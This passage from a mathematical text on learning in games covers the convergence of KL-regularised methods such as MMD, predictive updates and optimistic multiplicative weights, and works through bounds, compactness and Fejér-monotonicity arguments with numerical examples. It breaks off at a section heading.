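The penalty limits how far a player's policy can move from the reference. At a regularised equilibrium, a player cannot do better by switching to the reference, where the penalty is zero. The payoff it gains by departing from the reference must therefore be at least α KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ). That gain is at most D, the range of the player's payoffs, so KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ) ≤ D/α. Jacob and colleagues prove a matching bound for the average policies of piKL-hedge in games with any number of players, with an extra term that vanishes as training continues. Increasing α tightens the limit on distance from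 the reference but loosens the limit on exploitability.

The results in chess suggest that an intermediate penalty predicts human moves best. The strongest of the Maia networks, which are trained to predict the moves of human players at a given strength, predicted 53.2% of moves by players rated around 1900. Adding tree search with a penalty for departing from the network's predictions raised this to 54.3% at the best setting, but weakening the penalty further lowered it to 52.4%. In Go, the same method raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. At most of the settings tested, the programs with search also played better than the networks alone.

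In seven-player Diplomacy without communication, piKL-hedge with α = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. With α = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unpenalised search and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. In games among a mixed pool of programs, it scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best unpenalised rival. The standard error of each score was 0.7 points, so the evidence that it plays better is weak, but the evidence that it plays more like humans is clearer.

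These experiments support the choice of regularised equilibrium as a target, but none of them tests last-iterate convergence to it. The chess and Go programs used tree search, with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and the Diplomacy program played its average policy.

### When it is only a means

In most work on zero-sum games, the goal is a Nash equilibrium, and the penalty is a means of making the last policy converge. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, extend the method to games with continuous actions, such as bet sizes in poker. They prove that the penalised problem has a unique solution if the penalty is strong enough. They note that this solution is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so they replace the reference with the latest solution to get closer to one.

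Holeček and Lisý contrast RNaD, which provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, with MMD, whose exploitability stays above zero. In a matrix game, the difference arises because RNaD periodically resets its reference, while MMD, in the form they describe, keeps it fixed. The contrast is not a reason to put the penalty in the rewards, since both placements give the same step in such a game. With a fixed reference, both methods would stop at the same regularised equilibrium.

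For a fixed reference, a user can choose α from the bias bound. To keep the bias in the running game below 0.005, the bound requires α ≤ 0.0036, but solving the game shows that about 0.015 is small enough. A user who cannot solve the game has to rely on the smaller value, which slows convergence because the convergence rate and the largest safe step size both shrink with α.

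## Proving a linear rate when the regularised equilibrium is unique

With a fixed reference and penalty weight, a monotone game has one regularised equilibrium z*, so a convergence proof only has to track the distance to that point. Sokota and colleagues prove that MMD approaches it at a linear rate, which means that every step shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor. Suppose that F is monotone and L-Lipschitz, that the reference and starting policies are fully mixed, and that η ≤ α/L². Then

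KL(z*‖zₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(z*‖zₜ) / (1 + ηα).

### The one-step contraction

Write z for the current joint policy and z⁺ for the next one. Taken for all players together, the MMD step chooses the policy u that minimises

η⟨F(z), u⟩ + ηα KL(u‖ρ) + KL(u‖z).

Since z⁺ is the minimiser, a small move from z⁺ towards any other policy cannot lower this expression. Taking z* as the other policy gives the optimality condition

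⟨ηF(z) + ηα log(z⁺/ρ) + log(z⁺/z), z* − z⁺⟩ ≥ 0,

where the logarithms apply to each action separately. Constants drop out because the entries of z* − z⁺ sum to zero for each player.

The three-point identity turns the last logarithm into distances:

⟨log(z⁺/z), z* − z⁺⟩ = KL(z*‖z) − KL(z*‖z⁺) − KL(z⁺‖z).

One can check it by writing out the three divergences. Substituting it into the optimality condition gives

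KL(z*‖z⁺) ≤ KL(z*‖z) − KL(z⁺‖z) + η⟨F(z) + α log(z⁺/ρ), z* − z⁺⟩.

The inner product on the right combines the old payoffs F(z) with the new policy z⁺. Adding and subtracting F(z⁺) splits it into a pull towards the equilibrium and an error:

⟨G(z⁺), z* − z⁺⟩ + ⟨F(z) − F(z⁺), z* − z⁺⟩,

where G = F + α log(·/ρ) is the payoff-gradient field of the penalised game.

For the pull, the equilibrium condition says that ⟨G(z*), z⁺ − z*⟩ ≥ 0. The pull is therefore at most −⟨G(z⁺) − G(z*), z⁺ − z*⟩, which by the identity behind the uniqueness proof equals

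−⟨F(z⁺) − F(z*), z⁺ − z*⟩ − α[KL(z⁺‖z*) + KL(z*‖z⁺)].

Monotonicity makes the first term zero or negative, so we can drop it.

The error arises because the players respond to payoffs that are one step old. The Lipschitz condition bounds η times the error by ηL‖z − z⁺‖·‖z* − z⁺‖. Young's inequality, ab ≤ a²/2 + b²/2, bounds this product by ½‖z − z⁺‖² + ½η²L²‖z* − z⁺‖², and Pinsker's inequality bounds that by

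KL(z⁺‖z) + η²L² KL(z⁺‖z*).

When we put everything together, the two copies of KL(z⁺‖z) cancel, leaving

(1 + ηα) KL(z*‖z⁺) ≤ KL(z*‖z) + η(ηL² − α) KL(z⁺‖z*).

The last term is zero or negative when η ≤ α/L², which proves the result. The penalty contributes a KL term in each direction. KL(z*‖z⁺) produces the contraction, and KL(z⁺‖z*) offsets the error.

### Where the assumptions enter

The proof uses monotonicity only between z⁺ and z*, so the same rate holds for any game that satisfies the inequality for every policy paired with z*, even if other pairs of policies violate it.

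The penalty must also be compatible with the step, meaning that its pull is at least α times the sum of the two divergences that measure the step. A KL penalty with a KL step meets this condition with equality, but a squared Euclidean penalty with a KL step fails it, because KL can be far larger than the squared distance near the edge of the simplex.

The solution z* must lie in the interior, since otherwise log z* is infinite for some action and the equilibrium condition is undefined in this form. A fully mixed reference ρ guarantees an interior solution, because z* is proportional to ρ · exp(q/α). The starting policies must also be fully mixed, or KL(z*‖z₀) is infinite.

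Some proofs need much more than an interior solution. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, proves a linear rate for mirror descent in strongly monotone games, but its theorem uses the sufficient condition that every action probability stays above some ν > 0. The condition is there because strong monotonicity, in its usual form, yields a pull proportional to ‖z − z*‖². Turning this into a KL contraction requires an upper bound on KL in terms of squared distance, and the constant in that bound grows like 1/ν. A regularised equilibrium can have very small probabilities. For payoffs with range D, the guaranteed minimum is ρ(a) · exp(−D/α), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the running game at α = 0.1. Sokota and colleagues avoid the conversion by taking both divergences directly from the penalty.

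Policies can converge even when the parameters that produce them do not. Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, study natural policy gradient, which applies a KL-based update to the logits. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the policy unchanged, and the update can add such a constant at every step, so the logits can grow without limit while the policy converges. In their example with two actions, the correct policy is about (0.73, 0.27), but if the program clips the logits at 80, both logits reach that limit and the policy becomes uniform. With their modified update, the logits also converge.

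### The rate in numbers

In the running game L = 2, so the theorem allows η up to α/4. The table uses η = α/4. Its last column gives the number of steps from a uniform start after which the theorem guarantees a KL distance below 10⁻⁶.

| α | Largest η | Guaranteed factor per step | Actual factor near z* | Guaranteed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.9975 | 0.9959 | 4,200 |
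| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.999975 | 0.999959 | 424,000 |

Dividing α by ten multiplies the number of steps by about a hundred. For small α, log(1 + α²/L²) is close to α²/L², so the general cost is about

(L²/α²) · log(initial KL distance / target KL distance).

The dependence on 1/α² is not an artefact of the proof. Linearising the update near z* shows that one step multiplies the KL distance by about

(1 + cη²) / (1 + αη)², with c = 25x₁(1 − x₁)y₁(1 − y₁) at the equilibrium.

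The numerator is the outward drift of multiplicative weights, and the denominator is the effect of the penalty. At α = 0.1, c is 1.44 and the policies still approach z* for any η below 0.14, which is more than five times the theorem's limit. But even the best choice, η = α/c, only improves the factor to 1/(1 + α²/c), or 0.993. The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to 1/α² even with the best constant step size.

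The theorem's factor is exact in a Euclidean example that Sokota and colleagues give. In its simplest form, one player chooses a real number x to minimise αx²/2 + xy − αy²/2, and the other chooses y to maximise it. Here L = 1, so the largest step is η = α. The update is

x_next = (x − αy)/(1 + α²), y_next = (y + αx)/(1 + α²).

Squaring and adding shows that x² + y² is multiplied by exactly 1/(1 + α²), which is 1/(1 + ηα), so no proof under the same general assumptions can establish a better factor at this step size.

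### The cost of a given exploitability

With a uniform reference and n and m actions, combining the bias bound with the bound on exploitability from KL distance gives

exploitability(zₜ) ≤ α log(nm) + 2L√KL(z*‖zₜ).

To guarantee exploitability ε, we can give half of it to each term. That means setting α = ε/(2 log(nm)) and running until the KL distance is below ε²/(16L²). The number of steps is then about

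(4L² log²(nm)/ε²) · log(16L² log(nm)/ε²),

since a uniform start is at a KL distance of at most log(nm) from any policy. In the running game, the guarantee takes 28,000 steps for ε = 0.1 and 4.2 million for ε = 0.01.

The step count is this high largely because the bias bound is loose. For ε = 0.1, the bound requires a penalty weight of α = 0.036, but α = 0.1 is small enough. With α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees the target after about 2,000 steps.

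Averaging the policies of multiplicative weights also takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. MMD with a fixed penalty is therefore no faster than averaging at approximating a Nash equilibrium, but its guarantee applies to the policy in use. The last policy has the better guarantee if the goal is the regularised equilibrium itself. Sokota and colleagues note that the last policy converges exponentially fast, while the average policy's gap in the penalised game falls at a rate of order log t/t.

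### What an extra gradient or optimism buys

The limit η ≤ α/L² comes entirely from the error term. If the players could respond to each other's next policies, the step would use F(z⁺) instead of F(z) and the error would disappear. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, by Cen, Wei and Chi, analyses this implicit update for two-player zero-sum matrix games. Its results use s, the step size of mirror descent on the penalised payoffs. For any s up to 1/α, each step multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 − αs. At s = 1/α a single step reaches the equilibrium, because the equation for the next policies is then the equilibrium condition. The update is impractical because each step requires solving for both players' next policies at once, which at s = 1/α means solving for the equilibrium itself.

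Their predictive update (PU) approximates it in two stages. Each player first takes a trial step from z using F(z), which gives a predicted policy z̄. It then returns to z and takes the real step using F(z̄). Subtracting the logarithms of the two formulas gives

KL(z⁺‖z̄) + KL(z̄‖z⁺) = s⟨F(z) − F(z̄), z⁺ − z̄⟩ ≤ sL‖z − z̄‖·‖z⁺ − z̄‖.

By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least ‖z⁺ − z̄‖², so ‖z⁺ − z̄‖ ≤ sL‖z − z̄‖. The distance from the prediction to the next policy is therefore at most sL times the length of the trial step. This error is small relative to the trial step whenever s is small compared with 1/L, even if α is tiny.

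An exact identity for these games completes the proof. It combines the formula for z⁺ with the equilibrium condition, and uses the fact that monotonicity holds with equality:

KL(z*‖z⁺) = (1 − αs)[KL(z*‖z) − KL(z̄‖z)] − αs KL(z̄‖z*) + KL(z̄‖z⁺).

By Young's and Pinsker's inequalities, the earlier bound gives KL(z̄‖z⁺) ≤ sL KL(z̄‖z) if sL ≤ 1. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 − αs when sL ≤ 1 − αs, that is, when s ≤ 1/(α + L). Cen, Wei and Chi state the slightly stricter limit s ≤ 1/(α + 2L).

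PU evaluates the payoffs twice per step. Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) with the same entropy penalty needs only one evaluation, because it predicts from the payoffs at the previous predicted policies, but it must take shorter steps. The table converts the limit for MMD to the same step size s, where it becomes α/(L² + α²). The last column shows how much computation is needed to guarantee an exploitability of 0.1 in the running game, with α = 0.036 as before.

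| Method | Payoff evaluations per step | Largest s | Factor at α = 1 | Factor at α = 0.1 | Steps for exploitability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 1 | α/(L² + α²) | 0.80 | 0.9975 | 28,000 |
| PU | 2 | 1/(α + 2L) | 0.80 | 0.976 | 1,000 |
| OMWU | 1 | min{1/(2α + 2L), 1/(4L)} | 0.875 | 0.9875 | 2,000 |

For small α, the number of steps both prediction methods need grows like L/α instead of L²/α², and the number needed to reach exploitability ε grows like L/ε, up to logarithms. For ε = 0.01, PU needs about 15,000 steps, while MMD needs 4.2 million. When the penalty is strong, with α above roughly L/4, MMD has the better guarantee per payoff evaluation.

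Cen, Wei and Chi also bound the largest error in any action's log-probability, which can be large for rare actions even when the KL distance is small. With a shrinking step size, they show that OMWU has regret of order log T in the penalised game against any opponent. They tested both methods on random games with 100 actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. With α = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, both converged linearly and their curves nearly coincided. This fits the theory, in which the guaranteed convergence factor depends only on the step size and α. They did not compare the methods at their respective step-size limits.

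### The same contraction in preference games

In a preference game, two players each submit a response to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response is the preferred one. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove a contraction for a policy that plays this game against itself with a KL penalty. In the notation used here, their lemma says that if s ≤ 4α/(1 + 4α²), then

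KL(z*‖z⁺) ≤ (1 − αs) KL(z*‖z) − (1 − αs − s/(4α)) KL(z⁺‖z).

The condition is the same as η ≤ α/L², though it looks different. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and subtracting 1/2 from all of them leaves the differences between actions unchanged, so L can be 1/2. Substituting L = 1/2 into the MMD limit α/(L² + α²) gives 4α/(1 + 4α²).

The lemma adds the final term, which Sokota and colleagues drop in their proof to allow the largest step. At half the largest step, the coefficient of KL(z⁺‖z) is 1/2, so summing the inequality over all steps shows that the total movement, the sum of KL(zₜ₊₁‖zₜ), is at most twice the initial distance to the equilibrium. Nan and colleagues use this term to bound regret when the learner must estimate preferences.

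Subtracting a constant helps in other games too. The payoffs of the running game range from −1 to 2, so subtracting 1/2 reduces L from 2 to 1.5. At α = 1, the largest allowed η rises from 0.25 to 0.44 and the guaranteed factor improves from 0.80 to 0.69, with no change to the algorithm or the game.

### Tests of the theorem

Sokota and colleagues tested MMD with exact payoffs on the following games. A non-terminal history is a sequence of moves after which play continues.

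| Game | Size | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Four Diplomacy stage games | Payoff matrices of 50×50, 35×43, 50×50 and 4×4 | KL distance from the equilibrium |
| Kuhn poker | 54 non-terminal histories | Divergence from the equilibrium |
| 2×2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 471 non-terminal histories | Divergence from the equilibrium |
| Four-sided Liar's Dice | 8,176 non-terminal histories | Gap in the penalised game |
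| Leduc poker | 9,300 non-terminal histories | Gap in the penalised game |

The Diplomacy games are single turns of a two-player variant, with payoffs from an existing program's estimates of each position. Kuhn poker has three cards. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones, and in Liar's Dice they bid on hidden dice.

In the Diplomacy games, MMD, PU and OMWU all converged linearly, and faster for larger α. MMD used η = α, the largest step size its theorem allows when L = 1. All three methods converged even faster with step sizes above their stated limits. The theorem partly explains this for MMD. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting 1/2 from them allows L = 1/2, which raises the limit to η = 4α.

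MMD also converged faster than PU and OMWU, although for small α the other two methods have the better guaranteed rates. Sokota and colleagues plotted progress against payoff evaluations, counting two per update for OMWU and one for PU, but in Cen, Wei and Chi's algorithms OMWU needs one and PU needs two. The ranking is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear convergence itself.

For the poker, dice and board games, Sokota and colleagues represented a policy by the probabilities of a player's whole sequences of actions. This kept the expected payoff in the form xᵀAy, and they defined the divergence using a version of entropy adapted to the decision tree. They computed the equilibria of Kuhn poker and Dark Hex with Gambit, a game theory software package, and found that the divergence from these equilibria fell at a linear rate. Liar's Dice and Leduc were too large for Gambit, so for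 those games they measured how much the players could gain in the penalised game by switching to best responses, and this gain also fell at a linear rate.

In theory, the gap shrinks at a linear rate, but Sokota and colleagues' bound has an unspecified constant and holds only after an unspecified number of steps, because the penalty's gradient is unbounded near the edge of the simplex. Nan and colleagues obtain an explicit constant in preference games by assuming a bound on the log-ratios between policies. If no log-ratio exceeds V/α, the gap is at most √2(1 + 4V) times the square root of the KL distance.

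The proof also may not fully justify the step size in these larger games, α divided by the square of the largest absolute entry of A. This step size relies on the divergence being at least half the squared distance, as KL is on a single simplex, but the adapted divergence may only be at least μ/2 times the squared distance, with μ below 1. The rescaling in the proof then gives a limit of μ²α/L², but the paper's general condition omits the factor μ². For a player with two separate decision points and equal weights, μ is 1/2, so the proof only covers steps up to a quarter of the stated size. The experiments still converged, which suggests that the limit is conservative there as well.

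Sokota and colleagues also ran a simpler version that applies the MMD update separately at each decision point, with η = α/10. Its target is the agent quantal response equilibrium, in which the player makes a regularised best response at every decision point. No theorem guaranteed that this version would converge, but it did in all four games at every penalty weight tested. Its distance to the equilibrium sometimes rose between steps but fell roughly linearly over long runs.

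## Proving convergence to a set when there are many equilibria

Once the penalty shrinks or the reference moves, the target is again the full set of Nash equilibria, which can be infinite. A proof then usually shows that some measure of error tends to zero and uses this to derive a result about the distance between the policies and the set.

### A game with a segment of equilibria

Suppose the row player of the running game gets a third, safe action that always earns 1/5, the row player's payoff at the original equilibrium. The matrix is now

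A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1], [1/5, 1/5]].

Write d = y₁ − 2/5 and e = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The row player's actions earn 1/5 + 3d, 1/5 − 2d and 1/5, and the column player is indifferent between its two actions exactly when e = 0. The exploitability is

max(3d, −2d) + max(2e, −3e)/5,

which is zero only if d and e are both zero. The column player must therefore play (2/5, 3/5), while the row player can play any policy (2s, 3s, 1 − 5s) with s between 0 and 1/5. These equilibria form a line segment. At one end the row player always plays safe, and at the other it never does.

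### The compactness lemma

Let K be a compact set, meaning closed and bounded. Let g be a continuous, non-negative function on K that is zero exactly on a non-empty set E. Such a g is called a gap function. By the lemma, if policies z₁, z₂, … in K satisfy g(zₜ) → 0, then their distance to E also tends to zero.

Suppose it does not. Then for some δ > 0, infinitely many of the policies lie in

K_δ = {z in K : the distance from z to E is at least δ}.

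This set is closed because distance to E is continuous, and a closed subset of a compact set is compact. The function g is continuous and positive on K_δ, so it has a minimum m > 0 there. Infinitely many of the policies zₜ then have a gap of at least m, which contradicts g(zₜ) → 0.

Because K_δ is compact and g is continuous, g attains its minimum on K_δ. This minimum is positive because g is zero only on E. The set E is closed because it is the zero set of a continuous function on a closed set.

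In a finite game, the set of joint policies is compact, and exploitability is continuous and equals zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. So under any learning rule, if exploitability tends to zero, the distance to the set of equilibria does too. The duality gap in *Beyond Pessimism* is a similar function for the penalised game, as it is zero exactly at the regularised equilibrium.

### What fails without each assumption

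The function g(x) = x(1 − x) is continuous on the interval (0, 1] and vanishes only at x = 1. At the points x = 1/t, g(x) tends to 0 as t grows, but the distance from x to 1 tends to 1. The lemma fails because the interval is not closed. If we add 0 to the interval and set g(0) = 1, the interval becomes compact but g is no longer continuous, and the same points are still a counterexample.

The gap must also be zero only at equilibria. The distance that multiplicative weights moves the policies in one step is continuous and zero at every equilibrium, but it is also zero at every pair of pure policies. In the running game, for example, it is zero when both players always choose their first action, even though that pair has an exploitability of 3. A run that stops when its policies stop changing could therefore stop near a pair far from equilibrium.

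Boundedness fails when we describe policies by their logits. In the game with the safe action, suppose the row player has logits (0, t, 2t) and the column player plays (2/5, 3/5). As t grows, the row player's probability of playing the safe action tends to one, and exploitability tends to zero. But every fully mixed equilibrium has x₁/x₂ = 2/3, so the first logit minus the second is log(2/3), or about −0.41. Here that difference is −t, so the distance to the set of equilibrium logits grows without limit even though the policies approach an equilibrium.

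Some games have unbounded action sets. Lin and colleagues study gradient descent in such games and use the squared length of the payoff gradient as the gap. They prove that the distance from the players' actions to the equilibrium nearest the starting point never exceeds its initial value, so all the actions lie in a closed ball around that equilibrium, where the lemma applies.

### Policies that converge while their parameters do not

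Natural policy gradient, as described earlier, can send the logits to infinity while the policy converges. In the version with an entropy reward that Pattathil and colleagues analyse, the update for each logit, written in payoffs with s as the step size, is

θ_next(a) = θ(a) + s[q(a) − α(1 + log π(a))].

At a fixed point the bracket is zero, so π(a) = exp(q(a)/α − 1) for every action. These numbers need not sum to 1. In Pattathil and colleagues' example, a single learner has payoffs 2 and −2 and α = 1, so the first action would need a probability of e, about 2.7. The update therefore has no fixed point, and its parameters cannot converge for any step size. The example has only one learner, so interaction between players does not cause the failure.

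The policy can still converge to the regularised best response π ∝ exp(q/α). At this policy, the bracket equals α(log Z − 1) for every action, where Z is the sum of exp(q/α) over the actions, so all the logits shift by αs(log Z − 1) per step. In the original running game with α = 1 and s = 0.2, the row player's logits eventually fall by 0.022 per step and the column player's by 0.105. After about 1,000 steps, the column player's logits are near −105, and exponentiating them directly in single precision gives zero for both actions.

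In this case the distance from the logits to the set of correct logits tends to zero, because adding the same constant to all the correct logits gives another correct set of logits. These correct logits form a line, and the learned logits approach it but keep moving along it forever.

The modified update removes the terms that shift all logits equally:

θ_next = (1 − αs)θ + sq.

It produces the same policies, but its logits have a fixed point, θ* = q*/α, where q* is the vector of payoffs at the regularised equilibrium. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides gives

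θ_next − θ* = (1 − αs)(θ − θ*) + s(q − q*).

If the policies converge linearly, q − q* and the errors in the logits also shrink linearly. Pattathil and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most a constant times (1 − αs/4)ᵗ. In the running game at α = 1, the row player's logits tend to (0.173, 0.218) and the column player's to (−0.466, −0.023).

The proof first shows that the policies stay away from the edge of the simplex, where the entropy gradient is infinite. It requires a step size s ≤ α/L², where the Lipschitz constant L covers the entropy as well as the payoffs. This limit is therefore stricter than the one Sokota and colleagues obtained for MMD. An optimistic version avoids this dependence and allows larger steps. In simulations on a game with five actions per player, the first logit diverged under the original update even with very small steps, but converged under the modified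 one.

The modification helps only while the penalty remains. If the policy's limit gives some action probability zero, the gap between that action's logit and the largest logit grows without bound, whatever update rule is used.

### Distance to a set in norm and in KL

When distance is measured by a norm, the distance to any non-empty set E is 1-Lipschitz and therefore continuous, even if E is neither convex nor closed. For policies z and z′ and any member u of E, the triangle inequality gives ‖z − u‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ + ‖z′ − u‖. Taking the infimum over u shows that the distance from z to E exceeds the distance from z′ to E by at most ‖z − z′‖. The same holds with z and z′ exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most ‖z − z′‖.

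Convergence proofs for KL methods usually track the smallest KL divergence to the set instead,

D(z) = min over z* in E of KL(z*‖z).

D can be infinite, as it is at any pure policy in the original running game. For a fixed z*, KL(z*‖z) is still continuous in z if we count infinity as a value, because −log z(a) rises continuously to infinity as z(a) falls to zero. D is therefore continuous in the same sense when E is closed.

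The opposite order, KL(z‖z*), does jump. If the only equilibrium is the pure policy (1, 0), this divergence is zero at the equilibrium but infinite at (1 − ε, ε) for every ε > 0, so it can stay infinite while the policies converge. A proof that uses "the KL distance to the equilibrium set" must therefore specify the order of the arguments.

A lower bound on every action probability removes both problems. On the set of policies whose probabilities are all at least some p > 0, D is finite and Lipschitz whenever E is non-empty. A bound on log-ratios to a fixed, fully mixed reference ρ gives such a lower bound. For MMD, written as mirror descent on the penalised payoffs with step size s ≤ 1/α, the update is

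log(π_next/ρ) = (1 − αs) log(π/ρ) + sq + a constant.

The spread between the largest and smallest log-ratios is therefore at most (1 − αs) times the old spread plus s times the payoff range R. If the policy starts at the reference, where the spread is zero, the spread never exceeds R/α. Since π and ρ both sum to 1, the log-ratios cannot all be positive or all negative, so each is at most R/α in absolute value.

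*Beyond Pessimism* proves this bound for payoffs between −1 and 1, where R/α is 2/α, and uses it to show that the penalised duality gap is Lipschitz. Between any two policy pairs that satisfy the bound, the gap changes by at most three times the summed absolute change in probabilities, and this constant does not depend on the smallest action probability. The compactness lemma does not need the log-ratio bound, because the penalised gap is continuous on the whole simplex, but the bound is useful for deriving a rate.

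### Why a descent inequality may give only a lower limit

Many proofs establish an inequality of the form

Vₜ₊₁ ≤ Vₜ − cₜ g(zₜ) + εₜ,

where Vₜ ≥ 0 is a distance, cₜ > 0 usually comes from the step size, and the errors εₜ have a finite sum. Adding up all the steps gives

Σ cₜ g(zₜ) ≤ V₀ + Σ εₜ < ∞.

If cₜ is constant, the gaps have a finite sum and must tend to zero. If cₜ shrinks but has an infinite sum, only a subsequence of the gaps must tend to zero, so the guarantee covers the best iterate but not the last. For example, let cₜ = 1/t, and let the gap be 1 whenever t is a power of two and 1/t otherwise. The weighted sum is finite, but the gap equals 1 infinitely often.

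Franci and Grammatico (2021), in *Convergence of sequences*, collect many inequalities of this kind. One of them also allows the factor in front of Vₜ to be 1 + δₜ, where the δₜ have a finite sum. The conclusion is that Vₜ converges and Σ cₜ g(zₜ) is finite, but the limit of Vₜ need not be zero. (The Robbins–Siegmund lemma is the version for random sequences.)

One way to obtain a full limit is to show that the gap never increases. Lin and colleagues do this for cocoercive games, in which ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ λ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖² for some λ > 0. They measure the gap by the squared gradient length. With a constant step of at most λ, the gap is non-increasing and its sum over all steps is finite. T times the gap at step 2T − 1 is therefore at most the sum of the gaps from step T to step 2T − 1. This sum tends to zero as T grows, so the gap falls faster than 1/T. Cocoercive games can have many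 equilibria, but the result does not cover zero-sum matrix games such as the running example, because the left side of the condition is always zero in those games while the right side can be positive.

### Fejér monotonicity

The other way is to prove the descent inequality for every equilibrium separately. A sequence is Fejér monotone with respect to E if its distance to each member of E never increases. It is quasi-Fejér monotone if the distance can rise, but only by amounts with a finite sum. In KL, the quasi-Fejér condition is

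KL(z*‖zₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(z*‖zₜ) + εₜ for every z* in E, with Σ εₜ finite.

Suppose that, in a finite game, KL(z‖zₜ) converges for every equilibrium z, and that the lower limit of a continuous equilibrium gap g(zₜ) is zero. Some subsequence then has gaps tending to zero, and by compactness part of it converges to a policy z̄. By continuity g(z̄) = 0, so z̄ is an equilibrium and KL(z̄‖zₜ) converges. This divergence tends to zero along the subsequence, so it tends to zero along the whole sequence. By Pinsker's inequality, the policies therefore converge to the single equilibrium z̄, and by continuity the full sequence of gaps tends to zero.

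*Generalized Fejér monotone sequences and their finitary content* (Pischke, 2023) proves a general version for distances that need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality, including many Bregman distances. In the theorems it builds on, exact Fejér monotonicity requires only that the gap falls below any given tolerance at least once, while the quasi-Fejér condition requires this to happen arbitrarily late in the sequence, because later errors could push the policies away again.

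Neither half of the argument is enough alone. Franci and Grammatico give an example of a number that changes sign at every step. Its distance from zero, the target, never increases, but it doesn't converge because zero is not one of its limit points. In another of their examples, a point makes a quarter turn around the origin at each step k, at radius (k + 3)/k. Its distance from the unit circle tends to zero, but it keeps circling. It is not Fejér monotone because its distance from individual points of the circle keeps rising and falling.

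The inequality must also hold from the same time for all equilibria. *Fejér and Fejér\* Monotonicity* (2025) examines a weaker notion in which each member of the target set has its own starting time. Under this notion, the distance from the policies to the set need not decrease, and the points of the set nearest to the policies need not converge. The largest set for which the weaker property holds may not be closed, so a limit of the policies can lie just outside it.

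In Euclidean distance, Fejér monotonicity also bounds how far the policy can still move. If the current policy is at distance r from a closed convex target, all later policies stay within r of the target point nearest the current policy, so the limit is at most 2r from the current policy. *Weak, Strong and Linear Convergence of a Double-Layer Fixed Point Algorithm* (2017) states this bound. For KL, the same argument with Pinsker's inequality gives ‖zₜ − z̄‖ ≤ 2√(2D(zₜ)), where z̄ is the limit.

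*The method of cyclic intrepid projections* (2013) lists the related fact that a Fejér monotone sequence whose distance to the set tends to zero converges to a point in the set. In the games described earlier, fictitious play never converges to a single equilibrium, so it cannot be Fejér monotone there.

*Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) proves convergence in these two stages for players who adapt their own step sizes. It first proves that the distance to the equilibrium set tends to zero. It then shows that a combined distance to any limit point converges, so there is only one limit point. If the equilibria are isolated, the second stage can use a different argument. The policies eventually stay near one equilibrium, provided that their steps become too small to jump to another. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2022)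 uses this argument. The argument does not help in zero-sum matrix games with more than one equilibrium, because their equilibrium sets are convex and so no equilibrium is isolated.

### A run towards the segment

Moving the reference produces a Fejér monotone sequence. In each round the players find the regularised equilibrium r⁺ for the current reference r, and then use r⁺ as the next reference. At r⁺, the penalised payoff gradient is equal across each player's actions. Its inner product with z* − r⁺ is therefore zero, and the three-point identity gives

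KL(z*‖r⁺) = KL(z*‖r) − KL(r⁺‖r) − (1/α)⟨F(r⁺), r⁺ − z*⟩.

In a monotone game, the last inner product is at least ⟨F(z*), r⁺ − z*⟩, which is not negative if z* is a Nash equilibrium. The distance to every Nash equilibrium therefore falls by at least KL(r⁺‖r).

The table shows the game with the safe action, starting from uniform references with α = 1. "Always safe" is the equilibrium in which the row player uses only the third action.

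| Round | Row policy | y₁ | Exploitability | Smallest KL to the set, D | KL from "always safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.0335 | 1.119 |
| 1 | (0.341, 0.327, 0.332) | 0.409 | 0.174 | 0.0166 | 1.102 |
| 2 | (0.306, 0.358, 0.336) | 0.360 | 0.161 | 0.0084 | 1.094 |
| 3 | (0.269, 0.393, 0.338) | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.0043 | 1.090 |
| 4 | (0.249, 0.414, 0.338) | 0.374 | 0.100 | 0.0023 | 1.087 |
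| 5 | (0.246, 0.416, 0.337) | 0.396 | 0.064 | 0.0012 | 1.086 |
| Limit | (0.265, 0.397, 0.338) | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 1.085 |

D roughly halves in each round, although exploitability rises slightly between rounds 3 and 4. The distances in the last two columns fall by the same amount, up to rounding. At every equilibrium of this game, all actions earn the same payoff, so the last term in the identity is zero and each distance falls by exactly KL(r⁺‖r).

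For the same reason, the equilibrium nearest to the references in KL is the same in every round, and the references converge to it. *Fejér and Fejér\* Monotonicity* mentions the Euclidean counterpart: if a Fejér monotone sequence converges to a point of an affine subspace, such as a full line or plane, that point is the one in the subspace nearest the sequence's start. In other games, the equilibrium set can end at the boundary of the simplex, and the limit need not be the nearest equilibrium.

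### A compactness proof that can fail at the boundary

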